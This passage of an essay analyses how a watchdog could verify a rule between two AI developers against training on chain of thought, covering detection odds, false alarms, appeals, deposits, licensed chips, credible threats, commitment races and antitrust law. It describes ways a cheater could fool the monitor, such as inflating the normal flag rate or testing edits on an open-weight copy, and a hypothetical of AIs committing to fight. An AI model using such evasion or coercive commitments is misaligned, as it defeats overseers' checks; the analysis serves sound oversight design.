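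Cankaya applies the model to AI agreements. Let d be the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating. The rival is deterred if

d × C > G.

In A and B's payoff table, a lone cheater gets 5 instead of 3, so G = 2. In the earlier single-round calculation, the verdict arrives before the other side acts, so a caught cheater gets 1 instead of 5. That makes C = 4, and d must exceed 50%. If the verdict arrives later, the cheater keeps its 5. Aumann and Lindell define a weaker version of security for cheaters who keep what they gained, since being caught deters them less.

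If the verdict comes late, the cheater can only be punished in later rounds. The cheater loses 2 for each round without cooperation, or 2k over k rounds, so d must exceed 1/k. The last column of the table assumes that 0.1% of records break the rule, that each check identifies a violation half the time, and that there are no false alarms.

| Rounds of cooperation lost | Chance of detection must exceed | Random checks needed |
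|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | No number is enough |
| 2 | 50% | About 1,390 |
| 3 | 33% | About 810 |
| 10 | 10% | About 210 |

The watchdog would need about 6,000 checks to have a 95% chance of detecting cheating. If A and B will deal with each other for a long time, far fewer checks can deter it.

A breach that has to continue is even riskier for the cheater. If B has a 10% chance of being caught each month, it has a 72% chance of being caught within a year, assuming the watchdog's misses are independent from one month to the next.

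### When the threat of exposure fails

B may not fear detection if, as Cankaya warns, it can plausibly blame a mismatch on a malfunction. If B can explain away half of the breaches the watchdog finds, the effective chance of detection halves, so with ten rounds at stake the watchdog would have to find 20% of breaches instead of 10%.

The people who cheat may also not be the ones who suffer the consequences. A team that will lose its funding unless its next model looks good might take a risk that is bad for B as a whole. And a company that expects to leave the agreement soon, or to go bankrupt, has little future cooperation to lose.

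Deterrence is hardest when one undetected breach could win the race. Suppose a lone cheater gets a lasting lead worth 50 instead of 5, so G = 47. Losing ten rounds of cooperation would lower B's payoff by only 20, so even certain detection wouldn't deter B if the verdict came too late to take away the lead. If the verdict came in time, a caught cheater would get 1 instead of 50. The watchdog would then have to catch more than 96% of breaches, which would take about 6,400 checks under the table's assumptions.

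Training against the chain of thought probably wouldn't give B such a lead, since its main benefit is a model that looks better behaved. A secret training run during an agreed pause might give B one, so A would need the verdict on whether B kept to the pause before B could use the new model.

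## Acting on a verdict

When the watchdog returns NO, either B broke the rule or the watchdog made a mistake, and A can't tell which from the verdict alone. A needs a way to find out and a response that B will take seriously.

### Living with false alarms

Suppose the watchdog reads 10,000 of B's grader records a day and flags one clean record in 1,000. An honest B faces about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If each takes half a working day to explain, B needs five people working on them full time.

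Now suppose B breaks the rule in 0.2% of its records, twice the limit suggested earlier, and disguises them so well that the watchdog recognises only a quarter of them. The daily sample contains about 20 of these records, so the watchdog raises about five extra flags, for a total of about 15. Chance alone would produce 15 or more flags on about one day in twelve, so A couldn't conclude much from a single day.

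Over 30 days the excess is easy to see. An honest B would produce about 300 flags, give or take 17, while a cheating B would produce about 450. But A has to know the honest rate to compare them, and B could raise that rate before it starts cheating. It could write untidy code that triggers five more harmless flags a day until A regards 15 as normal, then tidy the code and commit real breaches that trigger the same number of flags.

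Readers of Cankaya's draft made a similar objection to its inspector agents, the AI programs that would judge the sampled records. They argued that a cheater could stay within the noise instead of evading the samples, because the other side would learn from false alarms to ignore anomalies. In the deterrence arithmetic above, a flagged cheater counts as caught, which is no longer true once people dismiss most flags.

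### Appealing against a flag

The team behind the auditor in a box proposes to settle false alarms inside the enclave. After a flag, the inspected party has a fixed time to clear itself in one of two ways:

- **A correction.** It makes a small change to the data, such as fixing a typing error that confused the model, and the box runs the check again.
- **A second question.** It proposes another question whose answer would show that the flag was wrong. For example, the name of a public figure in the data might really be the internal name of a product.

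The box evaluates both kinds of appeal under prompts that both parties have signed, so B can't use an appeal to send data out, and A can't use one to widen the inspection.

Suppose the watchdog flags one of B's graders for reading a field called "reasoning". The field actually holds the type of task, and "reasoning" is one of the types. B could rename the field and ask for another check, or propose the question "Does this field ever contain text that the model wrote?"

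The team argues that a wrongly accused party will always have exonerating evidence, because some fact must make the flag wrong, and that a guilty party will have none. It concludes that appeals can resolve almost any dispute, so the parties can accept a more sensitive watchdog.

The first half of the argument is too optimistic. A fact that clears an honest B must exist, but B may have no record of it. If staff dropped a version of a model for a good reason that they discussed only in a meeting, the box has nothing to read. The evidence may also belong to a supplier who won't share it, or B may want to keep it secret. A has to sign the second question, so its wording can reveal information to A, such as the name of a product in the team's example.

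A guilty party may also find a way to be cleared. Renaming the field would clear an honest B, but it might equally fool the watchdog if the field did contain the chain of thought. This kind of correction shows only that the watchdog was relying on the name. The second question is better evidence because it is about what the field contains.

The team expects some parties to try one edit after another until something works, so it proposes a public log that nobody can alter. The log would record every appeal, including rejected ones, with a short description of each successful change, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A dishonest party's repeated failures would then stand out from an honest party's occasional success on the first try. But if the watchdog has open weights, B can test edits on a private copy and submit only the one that works.

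Whether appeals justify a more sensitive watchdog depends on how often guilty developers win them. Suppose a watchdog catches 80% of breaches but also reports 40% of clean runs, which makes it slightly too inaccurate to deter cheating in the earlier single-round calculation. If appeals overturn 80% of the false reports and 10% of the true ones, the reports that stand cover 72% of breaches and 8% of clean runs. With so few false reports, the watchdog needs to catch only 56% of breaches to deter cheating, so it now does. If guilty developers instead win 40% of their appeals, it catches only 48% of breaches and no longer deters cheating.

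### Malfunction or malice

Cankaya writes that a failed check could be caused by a covert attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or inspection software that misjudged an unusual case. Accepting every excuse would weaken deterrence, but if A treats every bug as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

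Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system first, to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. They would also agree on a procedure in which the inspected side discloses more at each step, until the parties can tell whether error or malice caused the failure. The draft doesn't specify the steps, but for A and B they might be as follows.

| Step | What B discloses | What the step can settle |
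|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check on another computer | Nothing new | Whether a random fault caused the failure |
| Check a few hundred similar records | More files, to the watchdog only | Whether the failure is part of a pattern |
| Hear B's appeal | The answer to one more question | Whether the watchdog misread the evidence |
| Send in engineers whom both companies approve | Machines, code history and staff messages, to the engineers only | Who caused the failure, and whether they did it deliberately |
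| Apply a deadline | Nothing | B takes the penalty for a failure it can't explain |

Several failures can give better evidence than one of whether B broke the rules deliberately. A software bug will affect similar records whether or not this helps B, while deliberate breaches will cluster where B benefits. Suppose a tenth of B's records concern its next flagship model. If eight faults occurred at random across all the records, the chance that at least four would be in that tenth is about 0.5%.

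Without a deadline, a guilty B could prolong the investigation until it had released its model. But with a deadline, an honest company that has lost a log may also be punished, so B should be able to survive the penalty for an unexplained failure.

A could abuse the procedure by raising false suspicions to learn more about B. To discourage this, A could pay for every investigation that clears B. Cankaya also suggests that, in a dispute, the sealed computers could release only the fingerprints of the records in question. B would then know what it had to explain, and A would learn nothing about the contents.

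Under A and B's rule, an accident counts as a breach, but the penalty can depend on intent. After an accident, B could return to its last clean checkpoint and train again from there, while a deliberate breach might end the agreement.

### What a verdict can trigger

| Response | Who can block it | Between companies | Between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report to the other side | B, by withholding evidence, unless silence counts as NO | Works | Works, and gives grounds for diplomatic pressure |
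| Release from the agreement | Nobody, because A only has to stop complying | Works, but A also loses the benefits of the agreement | Works in the same way |
| A forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the money, or a court that freezes it | Works if the deposit is large enough | Weak, because a powerful state can put pressure on the holder |
| A court or regulator | The judge or official; B can also delay with appeals | Works slowly, and only if the agreement is lawful | Weak, because no court can force a powerful state to obey |
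| Hardware that refuses to run | Whoever controls the licences; a state can also make other chips | Needs an outsider to control the licences | Possible in principle, but nobody has built the hardware |

A deposit can deter cheating even if A and B will never deal with each other again. Suppose each leaves a sum F with a neutral holder and loses it after a NO. Let d be the detection rate and f the false report rate. With the usual payoffs, if the other side complies, a developer earns 3 − fF on average by complying and 5 − dF by cheating. Complying is better if F exceeds 2/(d − f). With 60% detection and 10% false reports, F must exceed 4, which is more than a developer earns by complying for a round. An honest developer would also lose an average of more than 0.4 per round to false reports. B's forfeited deposit should not go to A, because A would then profit from false reports against B.

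Hardware could prevent a breach instead of punishing it, as the sealed chips described earlier would. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the chips, point out that punishment may not deter a terrorist group, which may be indifferent to it, or a powerful state, which can resist it.

The owner controls what information reaches the chips, so it could block a signal telling them to stop. Petrie and colleagues would instead have the chips require a licence that expires. After a NO, the licensing authority would withhold the next licence, and the chips would stop when the old one ran out. Requiring a majority of governments to sign each licence would be a compromise between requiring all of them, which would let any one government shut down everyone's chips, and requiring only one, which would let a cheater keep running with the help of a single friendly government.

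In a milder version, owners would bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to cancel early. The chips could prove to others that they were bound. Two rivals could take turns binding a few chips at a time, so that neither risked much by going first. They could also promise to renew well before the period ended, so that a failure to renew would be a warning. A state that makes its own chips could still leave the arrangement gradually by producing ordinary ones.

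Petrie and colleagues also modelled whether states would stay in such an agreement. In their model, the agreement is stable if a state that left would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race, racing carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning is less than about 1.5 times as good as the agreement. If the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, leaving at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is close to the break-even point.

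### Empty threats and automatic penalties

A certificate restrains B only if failing to get one has consequences and B believes that A will impose them. Clifton's agenda (in the version posted by the Effective Altruism Foundation) explains that a threat isn't credible if the party making it would have no reason to carry it out when the time came.

Suppose A threatens to end the agreement forever after one breach. B can foresee that A would rather forgive once B has cheated and apologised, because ending the agreement would cost A 2 in every later round. Suspending the agreement for two or three rounds would cost A less, so it is a more credible threat. But people sometimes punish others at their own expense. The agenda cites experiments in which people typically refused an unfair share of a sum of money, even though refusing left them with nothing.

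A could remove B's doubts by making the penalty automatic, but then nobody could stop it after a mistaken verdict. Suppose one inspection in 1,000 still ends in a false NO after appeals, and the watchdog inspects both companies every week. The chance of at least one false NO is about 10% in a year and 65% in ten years. If a single NO permanently ended the agreement, the agreement would probably not last a decade even if neither company cheated.

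In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä gives the example of Soviet nuclear systems that could presumably retaliate based on sensor readings alone, with minimal human involvement. Such mechanisms are credible because they are simple enough for outsiders to understand, but they can't adapt to surprises. Nuclear deterrence has nearly led to mistaken launches over details such as unusual weather. Leskelä notes that the Soviet Union barely mentioned its system to outsiders, and a device can't deter people who don't know about it.

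A and B could automate only penalties they can reverse. For example, a NO might immediately delay B's next release by two weeks, but B would keep its deposit and the agreement would stay in force at least until the investigation ended.

### Why binding promises can be dangerous

Even a perfectly reliable system for binding promises could do harm. A could use it to prove that its AI will publish B's secrets unless B pays, and B would be more likely to pay if a trusted inspector had confirmed the threat.

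Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes a further danger, which is that agents may be pushed to commit early, when they still know little about the world or one another. Agents that care only about consequences give in to credible threats, so each gains by committing before the others do. If two agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments, they may lock themselves into a disaster.

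In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying differently. The first objects to anyone who demands more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution gives them, and the second uses the Nash solution. Suppose they are dividing 100 computers, and the second AI can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If the first AI demands 67 because it considers that fair, the second considers it a bully and is bound to fight.

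Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early could make even intelligent agents act before they had foreseen this and chosen wiser commitments. Severe threats are fairly rare among people, but an AI could bind itself simply by changing its code, and might be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big. There is no accepted solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the method might stop a small conflict between two commitments from escalating.

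### Safer promises

The agenda's own remedy is a more careful kind of commitment. Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 1, and each can bind itself to fight unless the other gives way. If only one binds itself, it gets the whole prize. If neither does, they split the prize equally, and if both do, they fight and each loses 1. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each binds itself one time in three, so they fight one time in nine. Each gets 1/3 on average.

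Both would do better if they committed to fight only if the other refused a particular split, as long as that split gave each of them more than 1/3. This fails if they have different splits in mind, as the two AIs dividing the computers do. The Effective Altruism Foundation version therefore suggests that they could commit to a bargaining procedure instead, such as taking turns to make offers.

The agenda also proposes surrogate goals. An agent that expects threats adopts an extra goal that it doesn't value, and makes this goal slightly easier to threaten than its real ones. A rational extortionist would then threaten the extra goal, and carrying out the threat would do the agent no real harm. For this to work, the agent would have to convince others that it would respond as if it cared about the extra goal. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so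 that each side can withdraw after seeing the other's commitment, although this could start new races over the final decision.

Leskelä thinks that advanced verification will help cooperation more than extortion. Verifying a commitment takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has no reason to help. For example, a kidnapper couldn't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they work better for threats than for complicated agreements. Leskelä also hopes that the builders of a verification system could add rules against using it for extortion.

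A and B could apply this by having the watchdog certify a promise only if everyone the promise targets has signed it. B might agree in advance to lose a deposit if it cheats, but it wouldn't willingly sign a threat to publish its secrets. However, requiring signatures wouldn't protect people outside the agreement.

Companies in a price-fixing cartel have much the same problem as A and B, because each can gain by secretly undercutting the others. A watchdog could read all their sales records and confirm that nobody had done so. Every company would have agreed to this arrangement, but their customers would pay higher prices.

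### What competition law allows

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and it may stop AI developers from agreeing to slow down. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) described the conflict between competition law and cooperation on AI. An article in Lawfare warned that AI companies might avoid working together on safety for fear of an investigation. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) considered whether US law might prevent a coordinated, verified pause.

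The main US antitrust statute is the Sherman Act. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal analysis published after Amodei's call for slower development, opponents could describe such an agreement as a restriction on output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers some joint research, gives only partial protection.

Lawyers quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at why the companies made it. He thinks the developers should have emphasised joint safety procedures and presented slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe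 increases output and that the law protects agreements to do so.

A safety agreement can also be illegal if it limits how much its members do for safety. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to cut emissions further than the law required. A and B should therefore write their rule as a minimum, so each remains free to do more.

US officials were wary of a special antitrust exemption for AI companies. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of companies that wanted both an exemption and new regulations. An OpenAI lobbyist said the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*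 (2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

Four subscribers had already filed a proposed class action alleging that an illegal agreement to slow development would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

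Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites this procedure and a 2014 policy statement in which the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. But that statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

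A and B's rule should be easier to defend than a pause, because it bans one training method and lets each company decide how much to train and when to release its models. The watchdog also fits Mondaq's advice to limit the exchange of commercially sensitive information.

However, a watchdog could increase the legal risk of a pause. Matching a rival's moves without an agreement isn't in itself illegal under US law, so a company that pauses after reading about its rival's pause may be safe. But a jointly signed inspection plan would be clear evidence of an agreement. It would also help the companies maintain a restriction on output, since neither could secretly break it.

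If the agreement were unlawful, A might discover this only after a NO, when B argued in court that the contract was void and asked for its deposit back. A and B could reduce that risk by having the plan reviewed before they signed. A government could also require the rule by law, so that the companies would not be relying on an agreement with each other. Two states that wanted a slowdown could do the same by signing a treaty and writing its limits into their own laws.
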